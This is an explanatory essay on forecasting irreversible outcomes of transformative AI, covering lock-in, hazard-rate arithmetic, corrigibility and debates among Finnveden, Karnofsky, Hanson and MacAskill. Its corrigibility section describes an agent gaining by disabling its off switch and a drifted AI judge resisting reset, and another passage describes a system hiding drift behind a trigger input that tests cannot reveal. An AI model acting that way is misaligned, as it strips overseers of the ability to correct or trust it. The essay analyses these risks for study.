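# Forecasting irreversible long-run outcomes of transformative AI

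## What makes an outcome irreversible, and what a forecast of one has to show

Forecasting the irreversible outcomes of transformative AI means estimating whether advanced AI will settle some large feature of the future for centuries or longer, such as whose values prevail, who holds power, or whether people can still correct the AI systems they depend on. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Much of the literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks, or nearly all cognitive tasks, at least as well as humans. Philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters study the question using methods that range from conceptual argument to opinion polls. None of them can wait to see whose forecasts were right, so readers have to judge the forecasts largely by the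 methods used to reach them.

Two outcomes might do equal harm in their first year even though one is much harder to undo. A bad law may do real damage for five or ten years, and some of the people it harms will never get those years back, but the next parliament can repeal it. A regime is much harder to undo if its police, soldiers and officials are AI systems built to obey the ruler, and no one else can dismiss them. Rulers have always needed people in those posts, and people can refuse an order, go on strike or back a coup. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts that dependence among the checks that AI could weaken, because a head of state with loyal AI systems can do without a ruling coalition, and citizens whose labour and military service nobody needs have little left to bargain with.

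### Two definitions of lock-in

The usual word for the regime's condition is lock-in, which writers define in two ways that don't always agree. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman 2023, first posted in 2022) defines it by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and if afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance. The essay contrasts this with a definition from *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential. There, lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change", so it depends on what anyone is able to do about the future rather than on what will probably happen.

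Human extinction passes both tests, because it rules out the many human futures that were possible before it and leaves nobody to reverse it. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. But lock-in always applies to a particular feature of the world, and extinction locks in fewer features than one might expect. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates a better-than-even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, provided most other mammals survived. On that view, extinction locks in the absence of humans but not the absence of civilisation.

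A constitution that AI systems enforce but that voters can amend by a two-thirds majority is not locked in by Ord's test, because the voters can change it. By the predictive test, it would count as locked in if a well-informed observer expected the voters to leave it alone for a million years, even though they could still amend it. The Forethought essay treats such cases as central, where people in power could alter the society they have made but won't. Finnveden and colleagues add that ability is hard to define once designers can build agents to dislike certain changes. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI guard can open a door if it holds the key but was built never to want to use it.

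Ord's test and the predictive test disagree about a society that has reflected on its values for a very long time and remains open to new arguments, but is unlikely to encounter one that changes those values. Under Ord's test, this society is still free. The predictive test puts it in the same category as a society whose founder rashly made a first guess at the right values permanent, which Finnveden and colleagues list as a drawback of their own definition.

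For forecasting, the predictive definition is still more useful, because a forecaster can attach probabilities to it. Under this definition, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before. The drawback is that the term covers both good and bad outcomes, so securely enshrined human rights could qualify as well as a tyranny.

The definition must also specify whose uncertainty counts. If any drop in uncertainty were enough, merely learning a fact could lock in the future. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out the same problem with definitions of existential catastrophe based on expected value: learning that the universe is smaller than people had thought would count as a catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this by imagining an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and who still treats the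 weather or the DNA of future people as chance. Nobody has that observer's knowledge, so a real forecaster has to guess what the observer would conclude.

### Neighbouring terms

Most of the argument about AI concerns value lock-in, which happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Finnveden and colleagues use the term only for cases that last until the civilisation ends, or at least for millions of years.

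Path dependence is a broader and weaker idea than lock-in. An outcome is path-dependent if it would have turned out differently had earlier events gone another way, and many such outcomes are trivial or short-lived. The Forethought essay treats lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no bright line between the two, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall in it is "significant". In its example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence is created. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but the long-run future could still be better or worse on average depending on who won.

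Entrenchment is the process by which a group, institution or belief makes itself harder to displace. It often stops well short of lock-in. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. Entrenchment can also reinforce itself, since a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for twenty more. Stead and Hobbs use "structural entrenchment" for the endpoint of this process, an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, which is closer to what others call lock-in.

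Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, with or without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the term only if humans have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI systems does not by itself meet either condition, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy.

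Carlsmith counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, by which he loosely means an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, though he grants that one can question whether disempowerment qualifies. Disempowerment also differs from value lock-in, since AI systems that had displaced humans might keep changing their own values for a very long time, and humans might lock in a set of values while remaining in control.

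*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys definitions of "loss of control" and finds disagreement about whether control can be regained. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not necessarily imply permanent loss, while the one in the International AI Safety Report includes having no clear path to regaining control. The playbook therefore grades events separately for severity and persistence. A probability of "loss of control" is of little use to a reader unless it is clear whether recoverable episodes count.

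### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI system is one that lets its operators correct, retrain or shut it down. The term's standard source is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set four minimum requirements:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
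- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

These requirements assume that programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly at the first attempt. Mistakes in ordinary software are tolerable because someone can find the bug, stop the program and change it. A capable agent that maximises a fixed goal has an incentive to prevent this, because changing its goal would lead to outcomes that score badly by its current one. Suppose such an agent expects 100 points if it keeps running and none if someone shuts it down, and the chance of shutdown is 30%. Disabling its off switch then gains it 30 points on average, so it would give up anything less than 30 points to do so.

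An agent rewarded for shutting down on command can still have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by blocking the button, and if it is too large, the agent gains by getting somebody to press it. Soares and colleagues prove this in a simple model. The reward in that model can be chosen so that the agent gains from neither, but none of the proposals they examined met all the requirements they set.

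Operators can still correct most faults in an AI system. But if corrigibility fails, they may discover a wrong goal or a bad rule and be unable to fix it, and the error then lasts as long as the system does. Corrigibility is therefore important to forecasts of irreversible outcomes, even though it is a property of machines and not of societies. It also matters who can correct the system, since a ruler's AI police could be perfectly corrigible by the ruler and still leave the public with no recourse.

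### The arithmetic of lasting

Claims about permanence become easier to examine once they contain a hazard rate: the chance per year that a state of affairs ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the state has to get through each year in turn, so its chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*

Solving the formula for *h* gives the hazard rate that a claim requires. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/1,000,000), or about 0.000000105, which is a yearly failure chance of roughly 1 in 9.5 million.

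| Time to last | Yearly failure chance that gives a 90% chance of lasting | Yearly failure chance that gives a 50% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 950 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.44 million |

The historical record is too short to establish a rate that low. A regime with a yearly hazard of 1 in 1,700 would have about a one in twenty chance of surviving all of the roughly 5,000 years of written history. So even if a regime had survived that long, its record could not rule out a hazard thousands of times too high. Any claim about a million years has to rest on an argument about mechanisms, such as the argument that AGI would remove the things that used to bring regimes down.

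The assumption of a constant hazard also has a large effect on the estimate. At a steady 1% a year, a regime has about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. If the hazard starts at 1% a year but halves at the end of each century, the regime has about a 13% chance of lasting forever. So disputes about permanence are often more about whether the hazard keeps falling, and how fast, than about how fragile the regime looks today.

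Uncertainty about the hazard rate needs separate treatment. Suppose an analyst thinks a regime's yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1% or practically zero. The chance that the regime lasts a million years is then about one half. If the analyst instead averages the two rates to 0.5% and calculates survival from that, the result is wrongly indistinguishable from zero. Finnveden and colleagues deliberately separate uncertainty about the rate from the chance of collapse at a given rate. Their definitions let them call an institution 50% likely to be very stable, which is different from saying that it will probably collapse at some intermediate date.

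The same arithmetic applies to *entering* a stable state. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if society has some fixed chance each year of falling into one, it should be expected to end up there over a long enough time. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99% within five thousand. But if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough, the total chance never gets near certainty.

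### Possible, plausible, probable

An outcome is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone judges that the scenario is coherent and could happen, without giving it a probability. Calling it probable is a claim about its likelihood, ideally with a number, and in everyday speech "probable" implies that the likelihood is high.

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, found that scenario practitioners often use the three terms interchangeably and argued for keeping them distinct. Scenario writers treat plausibility as something every scenario must have, yet *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) reports no consensus on what it means or how to apply it. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reads the evidence as suggesting that people perceive plausibility and probability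 in much the same way. That would be a problem for planners who chose plausibility to leave room for surprises that a probability estimate would exclude. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues for combining the two ideas in a wider range of methods instead of relying on plausibility alone.

The practical danger in long-range AI forecasts is added detail. A forecast might say only that one company's AI systems come to run a country's police. Adding that a cyberattack had discredited the human police and that an emergency law was never repealed makes the story more coherent but less probable, because each added condition also has to come true.

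### Four claims to support, and no way to score them

A complete forecast of an irreversible outcome has to establish four things. With the automated regime as the example, they are:

1. The outcome can arise. AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials well enough, and loyally enough, for a ruler to manage without people.
2. It will arise, with some stated probability. Somebody gains the opportunity, wants to use it, and the others fail to stop it.
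3. It lasts. The hazard rate is low enough, or falls fast enough, for the period in question.
4. It could have gone otherwise. Some different event or decision would have led to a different long-run result.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For instance, showing that AI could run a police force does not show that the resulting regime would outlive its founder. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require separate evidence for each step in their own causal chains from a first failure to a permanent loss.

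The last claim is the easiest to forget, and *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a formula for it. In the framework, the value that an event adds through some feature of the world is the product of significance (average value per unit of time), persistence (how long the feature lasts) and contingency. A variant has a separate factor for the probability that the feature is present. In the basic version, contingency is Δ*T*/*T*, where *T* is how long the feature lasts given the event, and Δ*T* is how much of that time the event added. Suppose a coup installs a regime that lasts a million years, but a rival would otherwise have installed the same regime ten years later, with the same end date. The regime's persistence is a million years, but the coup added only ten of them, so its contingency is 0.00001. Contingency also bears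 on whether there was a lock-in event at all, since the predictive definition requires uncertainty about the outcome to fall, which cannot happen if the outcome was certain all along.

Forecasters normally test themselves by stating a probability, waiting, recording 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squaring the difference. A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Nobody now making forecasts will live to score one about the year 2500. Waiting can refute a claim of permanence but never confirm it, because a regime in its thousandth year may fall in the next. Nobody will observe the alternative history that would show whether things could have gone otherwise, and extinction would leave no one to score the forecast. People can check the nearer steps in a forecast's reasoning when their dates arrive, and they can look at how long-range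 forecasts from earlier decades turned out.

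## The 2022 argument that AGI makes lasting lock-in feasible

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument has three premises: people can store a detailed specification of the goal without losing any of it, AI systems can pursue that goal competently without drifting from it, and an institution that already dominates the world can stop anyone from disrupting it.

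"AGI and Lock-In" defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It doesn't assume superintelligence. It also doesn't claim that a stable institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, because the stabilising technology might take more work.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that AGI would make lasting lock-in possible, and they spend only a few pages on whether anyone would want it. They allow that the possibility might never matter, because humanity might go extinct, competition might push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection might lead everyone to the same values. They accept that a reasonable person could think any of these outcomes probable, but they think it unlikely that the future will stay unpredictable forever.

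### Storing the values

Until now, anyone who wanted to bind future generations has had to rely on memory or writing. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma created by a new technology, and they didn't record enough for readers to work out what they would have said. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and ask it questions. The mind might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders.

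Such a mind would be a very long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips a bit. Digital error correction guards against this through redundancy. In the simplest scheme, the institution keeps three copies, compares them at regular intervals, and overwrites any copy that the other two outvote. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the comparison takes place, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is

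3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Each further pair of copies makes an error roughly 30 times rarer again. The middle column below shows this. The right-hand column keeps each copy's error rate at 1% but supposes that about a tenth of the errors come from events that corrupt every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, independent errors | Chance that the majority is wrong, some errors shared |
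|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

For stored information to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly failure rate can be at most about 1 in 9.5 million. If the institution compares its copies once a year and errors are independent, nine copies keep a single bit well within that limit, and about thirty do the same for a million billion bits. Modern error-correcting codes need much less redundancy than plain copying. Correcting errors in computation is also feasible, because the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

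With shared errors, the yearly chance of failure never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many copies there are. At that rate, the stored values would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that errors are independent for small hardware faults, but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. They propose spreading the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could reach them all. This would not protect against a shared design fault, such as a bug in a repair program that every site runs.

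Error correction also preserves only the stored data, so the AI systems that apply a constitution could come to interpret it differently even if its text stayed identical for a million years.

### Pursuing the values without drift

AI systems can preserve an institution's goals only if someone first gives them those goals, a challenge researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level systems would be good enough. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying how each one thinks. Its founders might also accept a system that shared most of their values if the alternative was handing power to successive human generations. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect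 misaligned AI systems, rather than humans, to end up ruling the world.

A system that starts out aligned still has to keep learning, and learning might change its values. Its values wouldn't change this way if designers could keep its goals fully separate from its knowledge. Human minds don't seem to work like that. People's values are spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. If AGI is similar, new experiences could occasionally shift its values too.

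An AI judge's motives could change over two hundred years of applying a founder's law. The simplest safeguard is to reset the judge to a tested state after every case, which gives it little time to change. Frequent resets would make it impossible to do jobs that require years of accumulated knowledge. In those jobs, other AI systems that had absorbed less of that knowledge would supervise the worker and keep retesting its motives.

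When an important new kind of case arises, the institution could start an unaltered copy of the judge from the founding. This copy hasn't drifted, but it has no information about the past two centuries, and whoever briefs it could slant the briefing. The essay proposes starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them debate both the verdict and the best way to brief further copies.

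Majority votes among many judges would remove random drift, just as they remove random errors in stored bits, but in both cases they fail when most copies make the same error. Judges that began as identical copies probably have the same blind spots, so an argument that persuades one of them to abandon the founder's law may well persuade the majority.

As a fallback, an institution could avoid challenges to its values. It could note which arguments unsettle its AI systems and build weaker AI to keep those arguments away from them. It could also stop philosophical inquiry or, at the extreme, halt all technological and social change so that no situation arose that its founders hadn't considered. Even incoherent values could survive this way, because nobody would discover the incoherence.

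A system that had drifted might also hide it. Testers cannot generate every input that the system could later recognise. For instance, finding the factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but checking them is easy. A system could therefore behave well until somebody showed it the factors of one particular number, and no test would reveal this in advance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system closely whenever such an input appears and using tools to read its internal computations. They think an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could, more likely than not, eventually build it.

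These guards work best on corrigible systems, and a judge that has drifted has reason to resist the reset that it needs.

Finnveden and colleagues are least confident in this premise, though they consider their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They also think that all institutions that keep doing philosophy might converge on similar behaviour. In that case, only institutions that refused such inquiry could preserve a wide variety of values.

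### Holding off everyone else

The third premise is about an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It doesn't cover how an institution would gain that dominance or which one might.

Natural threats are the easier kind to deal with. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that rate held for a million years, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving, so the premise holds only if an AI-run civilisation is tougher than a human one, which it probably would be. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy instead. Biological diseases wouldn't affect them. To outlast the Earth, the institution would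 have to spread into space within the next few billion years.

People are a harder problem for the institution. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, strikes couldn't bring it down, so opponents would have to attack it. At the extreme, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. The essay estimates that computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow end would cut the annual cost to under $20 trillion, and one decade at the fast end would cut it to just over $2 trillion.

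Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping to parts of space outside its control. It could do this and still let the population change its laws by voting. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage under a centralised power but not in a decentralised world. This is the problem of shared errors again, since a million identical AI guards offer little protection against a flaw they all share.

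### Why past regimes fell

No government has lasted anything like a million years. The essay covers the main reasons governments have fallen and whether those reasons would still apply with AGI.

Foreign intervention ended many past regimes. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single institution that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals, at least on Earth.

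Rulers also age and die. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan treats succession as a central weakness of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, and their successors then dismantled much of what they had built. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that a lot changes whenever a ruler hands over power, and that over very long periods there are many handovers. A ruler who existed as software would never have to hand over power.

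Ending ageing might extend the average dictator's rule by less than this suggests. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that it would add only about a third, or roughly four years to an average of about twelve. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than natural death, and the risk is greatest soon after they take over.

Sandberg's average includes all the dictators who fell early, so it doesn't refute Caplan's argument, which is about rulers secure enough that death was the main obstacle to staying in power. There may be more such rulers now. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. The explanations he considers include medical advances and better strategies for holding on to power. If better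 strategies are responsible, ageing will cause a growing share of dictators' exits from power, and ending it would add more than four years to the average reign.

New technology can also bring down an old order by giving an advantage to people with different values, as printing did for Protestant reformers. Finnveden and colleagues reply that this matters mostly when the competing groups are roughly equal. If one coalition already dominates and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it likes, they find it implausible that an invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow it. However, an institution committed both to staying in power and to leaving its people's beliefs alone would have to give up one of those commitments if a new technology turned the people against it.

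The remaining cause is rebellion. If soldiers and police were loyal AIs, none of them would defect, and rebels without inside help would face a far stronger force.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude only that past instability isn't strong evidence against future stability. They don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and gaps in it matter a lot over very long periods. Suppose a regime faces four dangers, each with a 0.25% chance of ending it in any given year. It will last about a hundred years on average. Removing three of the dangers extends that to only about four hundred. To last a million years, the regime has to make every danger extremely rare, including any that nobody has thought of. The best reply is that most of the known causes of instability depend on either outside rivals or human supporters, and a dominant institution run by AI would have no such rivals and wouldn't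 need human supporters.

### Whether society must settle into some stable state

Even if lasting lock-in is possible, it might never happen. The essay's general reason for expecting society to eventually stabilise at least some of its features is that a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state accumulates over time. For example, a 0.1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 years.

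That result depends on the yearly chance not falling towards zero. If it starts at 0.1% but halves at the end of each century, the chance of ever entering a stable state is only about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that if stable states that now seem fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest some stabilisation had already happened. For example, a society that had made tyranny impossible for good would be stable in that respect. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument close to true by definition, because a society that had only secured itself against lock-in would also count as having stabilised.

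The argument also leaves open which stable state society will enter. Suppose the yearly 0.1% consists of a 0.09% chance of entering a permanent democracy and a 0.01% chance of entering a permanent tyranny. Democracy is then nine times as likely as tyranny to be the final outcome. Swapping the two chances makes tyranny nine times as likely instead, but the total is still 0.1% a year, so the 63% doesn't change.

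It also cannot show that a stable state would last. If society had a 0.1% chance of entering the state each year and the same chance of leaving it, it would go in and out indefinitely and spend about half its time in it, so the argument for permanence has to rest on the three premises about AGI.

In Karnofsky's version of the argument, a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, while even a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to lock society in indefinitely. He adds that digital people could think and act much faster than humans, so they might experience a very long stretch of history within this century.

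People might also have ordinary reasons to seek stability. If AGI speeds up technological progress and shifts of power, biological humans could live through many upheavals in a single lifetime. Rulers who only wanted to survive and keep their positions until they died might have to make society far more stable. A government could also proceed gradually. It might secure itself for a few decades and use that time to develop the technology for a few centuries more, without deciding at the start exactly what it wanted to preserve.

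Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise even without much deliberate effort if technology had matured, people no longer died, and AI systems could serve any goal equally well and with few resources. In a 2025 essay, MacAskill lists a wider range of mechanisms that could make outcomes last.

### How much confidence the argument can support

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely and still survive. A trillion years would involve space travel, unpredictable physical events, and possibly alien civilisations. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They assign a subjective probability of at least 20% to this being feasible.

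The 20% is their degree of belief that people could build an institution with a very high "pseudo-objective" probability of lasting, meaning the probability that their imagined observer of millions of civilisations would assign. It is not the chance that any particular institution would survive for a trillion years, nor the chance that lock-in will happen. Someone who accepted the 20%, and thought there was a 10% chance that anyone would succeed in building such an institution if it were feasible, would put the chance of a trillion-year lock-in at 2%.

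The argument itself might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. One of their examples is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for which physicists had argued that the risk of a global disaster was minute. Such arguments can fail because the theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out, or because somebody miscalculates. If *X* is the outcome and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

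P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the three premises, if sound, give an institution a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that they are seriously flawed, in which case the institution has the same 1% chance of falling each year as an ordinary regime. Its overall chance of lasting a million years is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, because the flawed case adds practically nothing. Its chance of falling in the first year is about 0.3%, more than 28,000 times the chance if the premises were certain to be sound.

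Under these assumptions, extra backup copies could raise the 63% to 70% at most. Raising it further would take better evidence that the argument is sound, especially about drift, where its proponents admit they can't rule out everything. The conclusion could still be true if the argument is flawed, because other technologies might make an institution stable even if the proposed guards failed. In that case, the second half of the formula would also add to the estimate.

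### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

The longest-running dispute is about rivals and began before the essay came out. In *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky had argued that governments of digital people might stay in power for tens of billions of years. These people's virtual environments could reset themselves whenever a forbidden change was about to happen, such as a new ruler taking over.

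In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that this ignores the cost. He imagines a competitive world in which digital people do almost all the work, and most of them have to work most of the time just to pay for their existence. A government that reset them would be replacing its skilled workers with copies who knew only the equipment and customs of an earlier time. Spying and censorship would add to the cost, and societies that avoided these expenses would outcompete those that didn't. Hanson thinks this has already happened to many totalitarian governments. He also doubts that surveillance would work very well, since rebels could speak indirectly and some of the enforcers might be lazy, corrupt or rebellious. But he makes exceptions for a world government without outside competitors and for places that are much cheaper to defend than to attack, and he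 worries about both.

In the post's comments, Karnofsky replied that a reset could restore people's minds while keeping the results of their research. He also pointed out that modern regimes have differed widely in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive. Hanson answered that Karnofsky still needed to show that a world government or a strong defensive advantage was likely.

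Hanson is right that resetting a virtual world does nothing to stop an attack from outside. But how much a society gives up through lock-in depends on what it locks in. Keeping a whole workforce ignorant of new technology would be a large sacrifice, while fixing the ruling family or the official religion might require very little.

Later in 2021, Karnofsky described lock-in as a weak point in his argument. He called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only informal notes by Riedel, a physicist. *AGI and Lock-in* grew partly out of an unfinished report by Riedel, so it partly fills that gap. Karnofsky also conceded that competition between societies was the source of change that technology seemed least likely to remove. He suggested that this competition might still end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming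 lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, the outcome might still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might fill the galaxy. Karnofsky added that most of his argument would hold without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

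Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He was sceptical that any one power would take over the world, and if one did, he expected it to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

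Finnveden and colleagues largely accept the point about aliens, which limits claims about trillions of years but not millions. Their proposed safeguards partly answer the other objections. Firms and nations drift partly because the people who work for them have their own aims, whereas an institution could test and reset its AI systems. Software stops working over time largely because the systems around it change, and a society that stopped changing would avoid this problem.

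But a country that used the strongest safeguards, such as halting research, repeatedly resetting its experts and waking a panel of ancient judges before every major decision, would fall behind one that didn't. Only an institution with no serious rivals could do all this without being overtaken. The essay's confidence about drift therefore depends on the dominance it assumes in its third premise, and Hanson doubts that anyone will achieve that dominance.

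MacAskill's book favours limiting competition between societies, partly to give humanity time to reflect before it settles on any values. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could also lock in its own values.

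## MacAskill's 2025 argument that early choices persist, and the case that effects fade

Many people doubt that anyone today can shape the far future, with or without AGI. They expect the effects of present choices to fade, because later events will undo them or would have led to the same result anyway. They usually make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill disputes this view in his 2025 Forethought essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He argues that several events that could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today would have effects about as persistent as those of extinction, and that people could foresee whether those effects would be good or bad.

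He first questions the exception. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if none did. If both chances are 50%, there is a 75% chance that something would replace us. So a person who expects the replacements to be just as good as humans should value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

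An AI takeover would probably also leave a civilisation behind, though one run by AI. Calling that a long-term loss requires judging that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement but distrust any judgement about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. A sceptic could consistently distrust both, but would then have no long-term case for preventing an AI takeover.

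### Six ways an early choice could last

History so far has been in constant flux, which is a reason to doubt that early choices will persist. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that flux can end, and whether it will depends on the mechanisms he describes, most of which would remove a past source of change.

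The best-known mechanism for persistence is an institution whose AI systems enforce a constitution. Such an institution would last for the reasons Finnveden and colleagues gave, though they assumed that it would already dominate the world. MacAskill adds that two rival powers could bind themselves with a permanent treaty if all their military and police AI were built to obey it. Developers would first have to build AGI, align it, and learn to read its internal workings well enough for each side to verify the other's systems.

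A global concentration of power would last because the people in charge would have no outside rivals. For this to happen, one group or alliance would have to get far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could make this possible even from a small initial lead. A world dictator might still reflect and give up power, but MacAskill expects dictators to be unusually prone to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, and they would never have to defend their moral views in open debate.

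The settlement of space could make the first division of property permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. For this to happen, settlers would need spacecraft that could carry AI and build an industrial base on arrival, and defenders would have to keep their advantage as weapons improved. On Earth, new weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks settlement could start soon after an intelligence explosion, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

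The first immortal beings could also hold power indefinitely without having to trust a successor. Immortality would require either a cure for ageing or a way to reproduce a person's mind in software. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would probably help the regime more than his long life would, because far fewer people in the government would be likely to betray him.

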